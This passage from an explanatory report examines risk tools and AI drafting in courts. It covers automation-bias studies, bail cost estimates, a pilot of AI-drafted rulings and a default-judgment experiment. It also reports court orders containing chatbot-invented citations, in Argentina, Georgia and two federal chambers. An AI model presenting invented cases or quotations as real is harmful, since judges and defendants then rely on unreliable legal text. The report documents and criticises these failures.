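Whether the court would reach 134 extra wrongful detentions a year depends on how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the judge stops catching. Suppose it wrongly recommends detention for 300 people a year. If the judge catches 60 percent of these errors in a 10-minute hearing, she prevents 180 wrongful detentions. If she catches only 15 percent in a 2-minute review, she prevents 45. The shorter review would then add 135 wrongful detentions, just enough to cancel the saving. If the tool made only 100 such errors, they alone couldn't cancel the saving, even if the judge missed all of them in the shorter review.

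Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides often add mistakes. A shorter review could therefore also reduce wrongful detentions, if judges with less time made fewer bad overrides. A court can't assume that cutting 8 minutes from the review will do harm, or that it won't. It would have to count errors before and after the change.

A court may not notice the harm, because somebody else often pays for it. If automation saved the court $400,000 but led to 200 additional wrongful detentions, the jail would spend $600,000 on them. Where the state pays for courts and the county pays for jails, the court's accounts would still show a saving.

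The tool may not save the $400,000 either. It would free 80,000 minutes of hearing time, or about 1,333 hours, which is less than a year's work for one judge and the people in her courtroom. Spending falls only if the court employs fewer people or pays for fewer hours. Otherwise the court saves time, which it could use to give other defendants longer hearings.

Counting the losses of the people in jail makes the threshold much lower. Baughman estimates that running the jail accounts for only about a quarter of the total daily cost of detention. If the same ratio held here, each wrongful detention would cost about $12,000 in all, and 34 of them would cancel the saving.

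### Costs that the estimates leave out

The cost of running the software is the easiest to measure. Mehmood and colleagues put JudgeGPT's monthly bills from March 2024 to May 2026 at about $64,000 in total. Several other costs appear less often in estimates.

A court that adopts a risk tool should first validate it, which means testing whether it predicts well for the people who will appear there. Researchers have measured the accuracy of many tools, but they rarely report what the testing cost or what it would cost to repeat it every few years. Sometimes the court doesn't pay for the testing. RTI International, a research institute, tested the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky with a grant from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. The grant kept the expense out of the state's budget, but the foundation had also supported the tool's development.

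Audits continue after a court adopts the tool, and they can require records that don't exist. Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so the researchers had to collect about 4,000 of them from judges who were taking the courses. To check the AI model's quality ratings, they had two lawyers read 90 pairs of judgments each. The lawyers agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A court that wanted to monitor its judges' use of AI would have to pay for this kind of work every year, and the $38.50 estimate doesn't include it.

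Litigation is harder to budget for, because a court can go for years without a serious challenge and then face one that affects thousands of cases. The Harris County lawsuit, which concerned cash bail rather than a faulty algorithm, ended in a detailed consent decree, a settlement that a judge supervises and can enforce. It shows the kind of legal costs that can follow when a court decides many people's liberty quickly and with little individual attention. The studies of Pakistan, Virginia and Kentucky don't include these costs.

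Some costs move to defendants when a court stops paying them. If a clerk no longer checks whether a missed hearing on someone's record is genuine, the defendant has to do it. He may need to take a day off work, pay for a copy of an old court file and find a lawyer who can explain it. Baughman priced some of the losses that people suffer in jail, but those figures don't measure how much work a court has moved from its staff to defendants. A government could find out by asking a sample of defendants how much time and money they spent correcting errors.

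Finally, when cases become cheaper to decide, police may charge people they would once have let off with a warning, and prosecutors may file weak cases they would once have dropped. Economists would expect some of this, since a lower price usually increases use. The research on JudgeGPT counts closed cases and appeals, but not new cases brought because the courts have become faster. A single year of results would probably be too short to show such an increase anyway.

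Even a modest number of new cases can erase the savings. In the invented bail court, the tool cut the cost of a decision from $50 to $10. If police respond by bringing 2,000 more cases a year, deciding them costs $20,000. But if the court detains one in ten of these people, at $3,000 each, the jail spends another $600,000. The added spending would exceed the court's $400,000 saving even if every decision were correct.

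## Whether judges defer too much to risk scores

A bail court can save money by shortening reviews only if its judges still catch most of a risk tool's mistakes. Many lawyers fear that they won't, because a score looks objective and disagreeing with it takes effort. The judges studied so far often disagree with risk tools. Researchers know much less about whether judges follow a tool when it is wrong.

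### What would show automation bias

Suppose a tool wrongly recommends jailing 30 defendants. Judges working without the tool would have jailed 6 of them, but judges who see the recommendation jail 18. The wrong advice has caused 12 needless detentions, which is evidence of automation bias. To measure this bias, a researcher has to know when the tool was wrong, what judges did after seeing its advice, and what they would have done without it.

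An agreement rate covers only what judges did after seeing the advice. The table compares two invented courts, each with 100 cases.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the tool is wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Cases in which judges would have made the same mistake without the tool | 4 | 6 |
| Cases in which judges make the same mistake after seeing its advice | 4 | 18 |
| Cases in which the tool is right and judges agree with it | 88 | 47 |
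| **Total agreement with the tool** | **92%** | **65%** |
| **Mistakes added by wrong advice** | **0** | **12** |

How often judges agree with a tool is a poor measure of whether they defer to it too much. Judges in Court A agree with the tool 92 percent of the time because it is usually right, and when it is wrong they do no worse than they would have done alone. Judges in Court B reject more than a third of the recommendations, but when the tool is wrong, they make three times as many mistakes as they would have made without its advice.

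Court B might still be better off with the tool. If the tool also prevented 20 mistakes in other cases, judges would make 8 fewer mistakes overall. But the 12 defendants it harmed would not be the same people it spared, and a court that looked only at its total would never find those 12.

### Laboratory experiments

Automation bias is easiest to measure in a laboratory, where researchers can choose when the advice is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged cases from testimonies with the help of an AI assessment. Some participants gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment, and others saw it first. When the assessment was wrong, those who had judged first came closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment, but not reliably in the larger second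 experiment. These results support having judges reach a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice.

Experiments with risk scores have found weaker effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a bail experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. A low figure is hard to interpret because participants who already agree with the tool have no reason to change their predictions. Even a few changes could do harm if most of them followed wrong advice.

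In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people in the United States through an online marketplace. (Green also criticises policies that rely on human oversight.) Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The false positive rate is roughly the share of defendants wrongly expected to cause trouble, out of all those who caused none. It was 17.7 percent for people who didn't see the score, 14.8 percent for those who did, and 10.1 percent for the tool alone.

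The advice made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. On average, they relied on the tool too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. They were also bad at knowing when to trust it. Participants who felt more confident in their predictions tended to do worse, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been in the cases they saw.

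The advice also affected Black and white defendants differently. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, participants moved their estimates 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white ones. When the score was lower, they moved about equally far for both. An average over all defendants would hide a difference that appears only with higher scores. The evidence for this difference is fairly thin, though, because the higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

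Green and Chen's participants were not judges. They earned a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, heard no lawyers, and faced no public anger if a defendant they rated safe later hurt someone. Field studies are harder to interpret, but the judges in them hear lawyers and risk public anger.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a modern risk score with real judges. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people arriving at their first hearing. The judge received the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't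 see the next number, so they couldn't choose which cases came with a score.

In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence told her about the defendant's job and family, and the prosecutor added details of the arrest or the criminal record. She then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial.

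According to the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), judges who had seen the PSA's recommendation followed it in 75.5 percent of cases. Judges who had not seen it made the decision it would have recommended in 69.9 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly attribute the 70 percent figure to judges who saw the PSA.

Most of the agreement therefore wasn't deference, because a judge can't defer to advice she hasn't seen. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Allowing for chance, the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points.

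The judges followed the PSA's recommendations more often when they saw them, whether it recommended cash bail or a signature bond. When it recommended cash bail, they imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, they granted one in 85 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 89 percent after seeing it. These changes roughly cancelled out, so judges imposed cash bail on about a quarter of defendants whether or not they saw the recommendation.

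As in the New York study, nobody could see how defendants would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compare the two groups as wholes. The last digit of a case number has nothing to do with a defendant's character, so each group should contain about the same share of people who would have returned to court on a promise alone. If fewer people in one group got a signature bond and came back, judges must have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people in that group.

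The published counts allow a rough calculation. Without the PSA, 487 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and didn't miss court, compared with 484 of 948 with it. This implies that needless cash bail rose by about 0.6 percentage points. Judges could also err by granting a signature bond to someone who then missed court, which happened in 218 of the 943 cases without the PSA and 221 of the 948 with it, a rise of 0.2 points. In total, errors rose by about 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also finds no significant change in the judges' errors.

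This result makes a dramatic effect unlikely, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial large enough to make it informative. But with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the raw counts leave a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Judges also saw the PSA in about half of their cases. If they learned to guess its recommendations in the others, the trial would understate the PSA's influence.

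The result doesn't rule out automation bias either, because the PSA's good advice may have prevented about as many mistakes as its bad advice caused. The trial's data could help separate these effects. A researcher could count the defendants who received the signature bond the PSA recommended and then missed court. If there were clearly more of them in the group whose judges saw the PSA, that would show that its wrong advice had misled the judges.

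The trial gives better evidence about the effects of full deference. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in 25 percent. If judges in this county had followed every recommendation, they would have made significantly more errors in predicting missed hearings and new violent offences, especially by demanding cash from people who didn't need that incentive. A large language model the researchers tested on the same cases also did worse than the judges, though newer models may do better.

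Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA affected men and women differently, making judges more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores. Judges imposed cash bail on 41 of 196 women without the PSA and on 33 of 204 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the PSA's formula doesn't use sex. The analyses are also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

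### Judges whose overrides help

Judges who disagree with a tool don't always protect defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a risk tool early. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

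These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges did better than the tool. The studies cover different tools and judges, and they also make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so they don't count an override as a mistake merely because the judge is more lenient. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were much harsher than the judges' decisions. Part of the PSA's poor performance may therefore come from the cut-offs officials chose for recommending cash bail rather than from how well it ranks defendants by risk.

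The successful judges in the mid-Atlantic city stood out for how they used information the algorithm didn't have. They overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked much the same in the records. They were not unusually lenient or strict, and they had about as much experience and similar politics and demographic backgrounds, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

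For example, the less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors in the case, which are better predictors. They also relied more on money bail, while the successful judges more often ordered addiction treatment or mental health counselling.

The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants whose records showed little risk. This didn't make their decisions any more accurate. A judge reacting this way would override a recommendation to release for reasons unrelated to the defendant in front of her.

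Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which factors mattered when they set money bail. The less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. A court could try to teach the successful judges' priorities, but the evidence for them is tentative. The study included only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the successful group numbers about six.

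The larger worry in this city is that judges defer too little, but the study's method can't show whether they also deferred too much. A judge who approved every recommendation without reading the file, including the wrong ones, would do exactly as well as the algorithm and so would rank above 90 percent of her colleagues.

### Kentucky's recommendations and protection from blame

The judges in that city did pay attention to the tool. Their release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just above that cut-off are hardly riskier than those just below it, so the recommendation itself may have influenced the judges.

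*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Before June 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points and labeled scores of 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. An officer phoned the judge, described the arrest and the defendant, and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes.

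After years of growth in its incarcerated population, Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The risk formula stayed the same, so the recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to judges who had already been hearing the risk levels. A judge could depart from it just by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

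Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share given bail that required no payment rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Her narrower estimate compares defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money than those just above it. Before the law, they were already 6.5 points more likely to get it, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. The difference, 6.2 points, is the first estimate of the recommendation's effect. That is an increase of about 40 percent relative to the defendants just above the line, only 16 percent of whom got bail without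 money.

That estimate may be slightly too high. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which officers could previously choose not to do, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She concluded that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the estimate is still at least 4.6 points, or about 30 percent.

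She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors in the formula. A judge doesn't need a score to know that someone who has never been convicted or missed a hearing is low risk. Yet the share of these defendants who got bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

If the recommendation told judges nothing new about defendants, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright suggests protection from blame. In her model, a judge requires money when

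chance of misconduct × blame for releasing > chance of detention × blame for detaining

Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of getting into trouble if released, and the judge rates the blame she would face for that at 10. Her expected blame for releasing him without bail is 2. If she requires money bail, there is a 50 percent chance that he can't pay and stays in jail. She rates the blame for that at 3, so her expected blame is 1.5, and she requires bail. If an official recommendation to release him lets her share the responsibility, the blame for a bad release may fall from 10 to 6. Her expected blame for releasing him is then 1.2, so she releases him without bail, even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

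The pattern in the data fits this explanation, but the direct evidence that blame influenced judges is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Some judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because they now had to give a reason for disagreeing. The recommendation also came from a statute, so the judges may have deferred to lawmakers more than to an algorithm.

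Albright's study measures what kind of bail judges set, not whether they were mistaken, so it also isn't a direct test of automation bias. But it does show that how often judges agree with recommendations is a poor measure of how much the recommendations influence them. Even after the law took effect, judges required money from more than half of the people for whom it recommended bail without money, yet the recommendations had raised lenient decisions by about half.

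Fear of blame could make judges reluctant to overrule a tool that recommends detention. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice bears the responsibility alone if that person commits a crime. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail had not been consistent with the man's risk assessment. If judges react to such cases, they may catch fewer mistaken recommendations to detain than mistaken recommendations to release.

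Officials can also use recommendations to change judges' decisions cheaply. In Kentucky, 90 percent of cases fell below the 14-point line. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4. The state moved bail decisions towards its own policy by setting the line higher, without hiring a judge or improving a prediction. A court that wants its judges to use a score but reach their own conclusions could give them the score without a recommendation.

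### Judges who ignore the score

Some judges hardly use the tool. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is an interview study of judges who ignored a recidivism tool. Albright cites it among research on the gap between how designers expect people to use algorithms and how people actually use them.

A judge who never looks at the score can't show automation bias, but she may still not read the file carefully. The state also keeps paying for a score she doesn't use. Her decisions may still match the tool's recommendations most of the time, as judges' decisions did in Dane County when they hadn't seen the PSA, so a court shouldn't count those matches as evidence that judges and the tool are working well together.

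When the numbers are ambiguous, interviews can show whether judges found a score misleading, useless or too much trouble to look up. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, because judges may not notice that they are relying on a score, or may not want to admit it.

### What the 2026 review concludes

After reviewing this literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools or use them as mental shortcuts. They think the evidence should ease fears of automation bias, particularly among lawyers. They point to frequent overrides, to the Wisconsin trial, which found no significant effect, and to Virginia, where the tool's influence on sentences declined over time. In their view, the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

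Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies and found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending where courts and other agencies used risk tools. But they rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion is a reasonable summary of the research so far, but a weaker reason for confidence. Most of the field studies measure agreement, overrides or average errors, which don't isolate the cases where the tool was wrong. The experiments on wrong AI assessments come closest to doing that, and they found that seeing the advice first misled people.

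The evidence is also nearly all American, and the best studies cover only a few risk assessment tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi searched mainly for work published in English between 2010 and 2025 and didn't try to find every study. They left out research on fully automated decisions, so their findings don't apply to procedures like Louisiana's bar on parole hearings.

Few studies follow judges for long, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more that do. Virginia's experience suggests that judges lose interest in a tool as its novelty wears off, but the judges there had sentenced people without one for years and could go back to their old habits. A judge who has used risk scores since her first day on the bench may have no earlier habits to go back to.

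Judges could also defer more as the tools improve. Most of the instruments in these studies are simple formulas with few inputs, and an experienced judge can often see what they leave out. A more accurate tool would give her good reason to agree more often, but because its mistakes would be rarer, she might stop looking for them.

Frequent overrides can also be a concern. According to the review, judges in Virginia tended to depart from the tool's advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black offenders, so more deference might have helped those defendants.

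### Police and prison staff in Spain

Reports from Spain describe far more agreement with risk ratings than the American studies do. Police there use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against someone who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risks, including the risk of reoffending. Both the police and the prison staff reportedly leave the program's rating unchanged in the great majority of cases.

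High agreement between staff and the ratings can't establish automation bias, as Court A shows, though critics often cite these reports as evidence of it. The ratings may usually be right, or the staff might have reached the same conclusion without them.

Workload is one possible reason for the difference between Spain and the American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research in other fields has found that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. An officer with a long queue of reports has little time to question a rating. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because American bail judges are busy too. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes, over the phone, and still rejected most of the recommendations to release people without payment.

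Differences between the jobs may matter more. A judge has a legal duty to make the decision herself, and in an American bail hearing, lawyers for both sides may give her reasons to depart from the score. A police officer or prison employee works for the organisation that adopted the tool and usually hears no argument against its rating. Albright's theory of blame may also apply more strongly to police and prison staff. If an officer overrides the tool's rating and someone dies, she has to explain herself to her superiors, while an officer who kept the rating can say she followed procedure.

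Staff may also influence the rating before it appears. Someone who answers a program's questions about a case can let her own view of the danger shape the answers, and she then has little reason to change the result. In Dane County, by contrast, court employees calculated the PSA from records, so the judge could express disagreement only through her decision. An agreement rate of 95 percent would be weaker evidence of deference in a system where the same person answers the questions and approves the rating.

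There is little direct evidence that workload or institutional role explains the gap, because the American studies didn't include police officers or prison staff. A police force could begin to test both explanations by asking officers, in a random sample of cases, to write down their own rating before they see the program's. If busy officers changed their ratings to match the program more often than less busy officers did, workload would be part of the explanation. The police could use later events to help judge whether the changes had made the ratings better or worse, but they would have to allow for the protection they gave to the people they rated as most at risk.

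## Whether judges check rulings drafted by AI

A judge who receives a risk score still has to make the decision and write her reasons, but a draft ruling already contains both. Suppose a man convicted of theft asks for a new trial because a witness has changed her story. The draft denies the request because phone records contradict the new story, and it cites two earlier cases. The judge can look up the cases in a few minutes. But if the draft leaves out a second witness who supports the new story, the judge will find out only by reading the file, and reading it reduces the time the draft saves her.

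Suppose a judge would normally spend five hours reading the case file and two hours writing the ruling. If she reads the whole file, decides the case, and then spends half an hour correcting an AI draft, she saves an hour and a half. If she spends an hour reading only the draft and looking up its citations, she saves six hours but never learns about a second witness whom the draft left out.

Writing out the reasons for a decision is also a way of checking it. A judge who can't find a convincing reason for refusing the new trial may realise that she should grant it, whereas a language model can produce a plausible reason for either outcome. If she reads the model's draft before she has made up her mind, its conclusion may influence hers, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

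### How many judges use AI

Few American federal judges say they use AI to draft rulings. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly. The most common purpose was legal research. Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, while three said they used it to edit them and two said they used it to make decisions.

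These figures are uncertain because only 22.3 percent of the judges surveyed responded. The share of the whole sample who had ever used AI could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the nonrespondents had, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, naming AI tools they used and then saying they didn't use AI in their work.

A judge may also receive an AI draft without knowing it, because law clerks and interns often write the first version of an opinion. The judges reported that their staff used AI somewhat more than they did themselves, and some didn't know what their staff used. About a third of the judges allowed staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited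 11 cases, 10 of which did not exist.

State courts, which handle most American criminal cases, are harder to survey. In *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, said that a survey of 135 judges in her county got replies from only 10 to 12 percent. Several judges there had tried AI but stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information.

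### The Los Angeles pilot

In early 2026, about half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began testing Learned Hand, a program that summarises legal motions and drafts tentative rulings, which a judge can still change. It can imitate a judge's style using samples of her writing. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* put the cost of the pilot, which runs into early 2027, at a little over $300,000, or about $50,000 per judge. The court doesn't use the program in criminal cases, although the contract mentions possible later use on requests for relief after a conviction. Michigan's Supreme Court already uses it to review applications for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases.

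The Los Angeles court requires judges to "review and edit the draft" before adopting a tentative ruling. Its spokesman compared the program to the research attorneys and clerks who have long helped judges with drafting. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that even a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, feared that the AI's ruling would become a reference point for all of a judge's later thinking.

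A clerk's draft can anchor a judge too, but a clerk has usually read the file, and the judge can ask what the draft leaves out and why. The judge can ask a program the same questions, but its answers may be as unreliable as its draft. Learned Hand's maker says its software checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources and gives the judge links to them. This should help with false statements and invented cases but would do less about anchoring, because an accurate account of one side's best points can still mislead a judge who hasn't read the other side's.

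The simplest protection against anchoring is for the judge to decide before she sees a draft. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu reports that three judges who use AI for drafting, including one in the Los Angeles pilot, said they do this. They described the draft as a starting point for writing, much like the templates that courts use for routine orders. Their accounts of their own habits may be accurate, but researchers who read the chat logs of JudgeGPT, the assistant for Pakistani judges, found that some judges had asked it what to decide. The Los Angeles rule requires a judge to review and edit the draft, which she can do without first reaching her own view.

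### An experiment with debt cases

Researchers have tested how well people check an AI's reading of court files in cases where a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person never responds. The court can then order payment without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Staff at the Los Angeles court first spend about four minutes per case checking the company's documents.

Judges miss many errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted. In 4 percent, the court should not have granted the judgment because of a major defect, such as the company having sued too late. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less money.

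The researchers then built an assistant to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove the date of the last payment. For each requirement, a search program finds the relevant pages in the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and a language model picks out quotations from them. The software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied and cites the remaining quotations so the user can open the page and check.

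Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. That should have produced 792 reviews, but the results compare only 204 from each group, and they don't explain why.

Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement, getting about 94 percent of these decisions right, compared with 88 percent for students without it. They also worked 25.9 percent faster, which saved about a minute and a half per case. They saved the most time, 34 percent, when checking the date of the last payment and whether the company had sued within four years of it, which involves searching many pages for one fact. The savings were smaller, and could be due to chance, when students had to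 look in only one place or reason about who had owned the debt.

The students usually noticed when the assistant was wrong. However, for several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly, which suggests a little automation bias. The assistant's correct recommendations prevented more mistakes than its wrong ones caused.

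The difference between the groups was too small to show that the assistant helped students catch the defects that matter most to the person being sued, those that should have prevented the judgment. Eleven reviews in each group involved such a defect. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these cases, and students with it rejected nine. Much of the overall gain came from the company's valid claims, which students with the assistant rejected less often.

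These results answer part of Green's objection that checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can check an answer faster than she can find it. Finding a payment date is one such task, because the user can check the date on the cited page. A judge can't check a prediction of reoffending this way, because no page in the defendant's file shows whether he will reoffend.

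The experiment supports a narrow use of AI. It involved civil cases, and the assistant answered yes-or-no questions instead of drafting a judgment. The researchers also linked each recommendation to the file so that judges could check it. A criminal judgment often depends on whether a witness was telling the truth or what a defendant intended, and a judge can't check either by opening a highlighted page. Another page in the file may also contradict an accurate quotation.

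The students used the assistant for a single session, and court staff who have used it for months may trust it either more or less than the students did. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court. Court staff have less time for each case than the students had, so they may gain more from the assistant but may also have less time to open the cited pages.

Two earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues describe also tested law students. One, by Jonathan Choi and colleagues (2024), found that access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, made drafting much faster with little or no change in quality. The other, by Aileen Nielsen and colleagues (2024), found that students worked 30 percent faster when AI highlighted the important passages in a legal complaint. AI summaries alone did not make their work faster or better, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting summaries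 to save courts time. None of these experiments tested criminal judgments or whether a judge would find errors planted in a draft ruling.

### Criminal orders with AI errors

Court records provide some of the missing evidence about criminal cases, but only from failures that somebody noticed. In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two years and six months in prison for theft. The judgment still contained a chatbot's message offering a section of the text, re-edited without citations and ready to copy and paste. In October, the local criminal appeals chamber, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, overturned the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

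According to Errepar's *Justice overturned* (2025), the chamber found that the judge had used AI on questions of evidence without supervision, and that nobody could trace the program's contribution. It considered this a violation of due process. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the judge also faced an investigation. Prosecutors challenged the annulment, according to the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The chamber might never have learned that the judge had used AI if he had deleted the chatbot's message.

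In the second case, a Georgia prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write a proposed order refusing Hannah Payne's request for a new trial, and didn't verify its citations. Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. American judges often let one side's lawyer prepare an order for them to sign, and the judge signed a version of Leslie's in September 2025.

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia listed nine citations in the signed order to cases that either didn't exist or didn't support the point being made. The justices cancelled the order, told the trial court to issue a new one, and barred lawyers for either side from writing it. They also suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and required her to take 12 additional hours of training. They did not discipline the trial judge, and only encouraged trial courts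 to review proposed orders carefully, since lawyers may have used AI to write them.

Leslie's proposed order in Payne's case was 37 pages long and the signed one was 33, according to Law & Crime, so somebody had edited the draft. The false citations remained, which shows that requiring judges to edit a draft doesn't guarantee that they check it. The mistakes also used up some of the time AI had saved. The justices complained that they had spent "significant time and resources" on discovering the misconduct and deciding what to do about it, which delayed their ruling on whether Payne should have a new trial.

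### Orders from two federal judges

Two federal judges issued faulty orders in civil cases in the summer of 2025 after their staff used chatbots. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law. His order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law, and relied on statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the record, according to a letter to him from Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a faulty opinion in a lawsuit by investors.

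In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The court had published an early draft that hadn't been through his chambers' usual review. He replaced it three days later, after lawyers for the state pointed out the errors. A second law clerk now has to review every draft independently before Wingate sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of every case that the final draft cites.

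Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research on the New Jersey opinion, although he had told his staff not to use such tools. The opinion was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, and it stayed on the record for about three weeks before a lawyer's letter led Neals to withdraw it. He has since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. A ban depends on staff obeying it, and another judge warned in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that law students may arrive in chambers thinking AI drafting is fine because they learned to write with it.

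These two cases are weak evidence about how well judges check AI drafts, because both judges said the drafts never went through the review that should have caught the errors. The cases are better evidence that a review procedure can exist without being followed, and that a judge may not know which drafts need extra care.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told senators that interim guidance sent to all federal judges on 31 July 2025 recommends independently verifying everything AI produces, warns against delegating decisions to it, and asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The guidance came out 11 days after Wingate's faulty order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* records Senator Grassley's demand for formal rules instead.

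### When several people miss the same fake case

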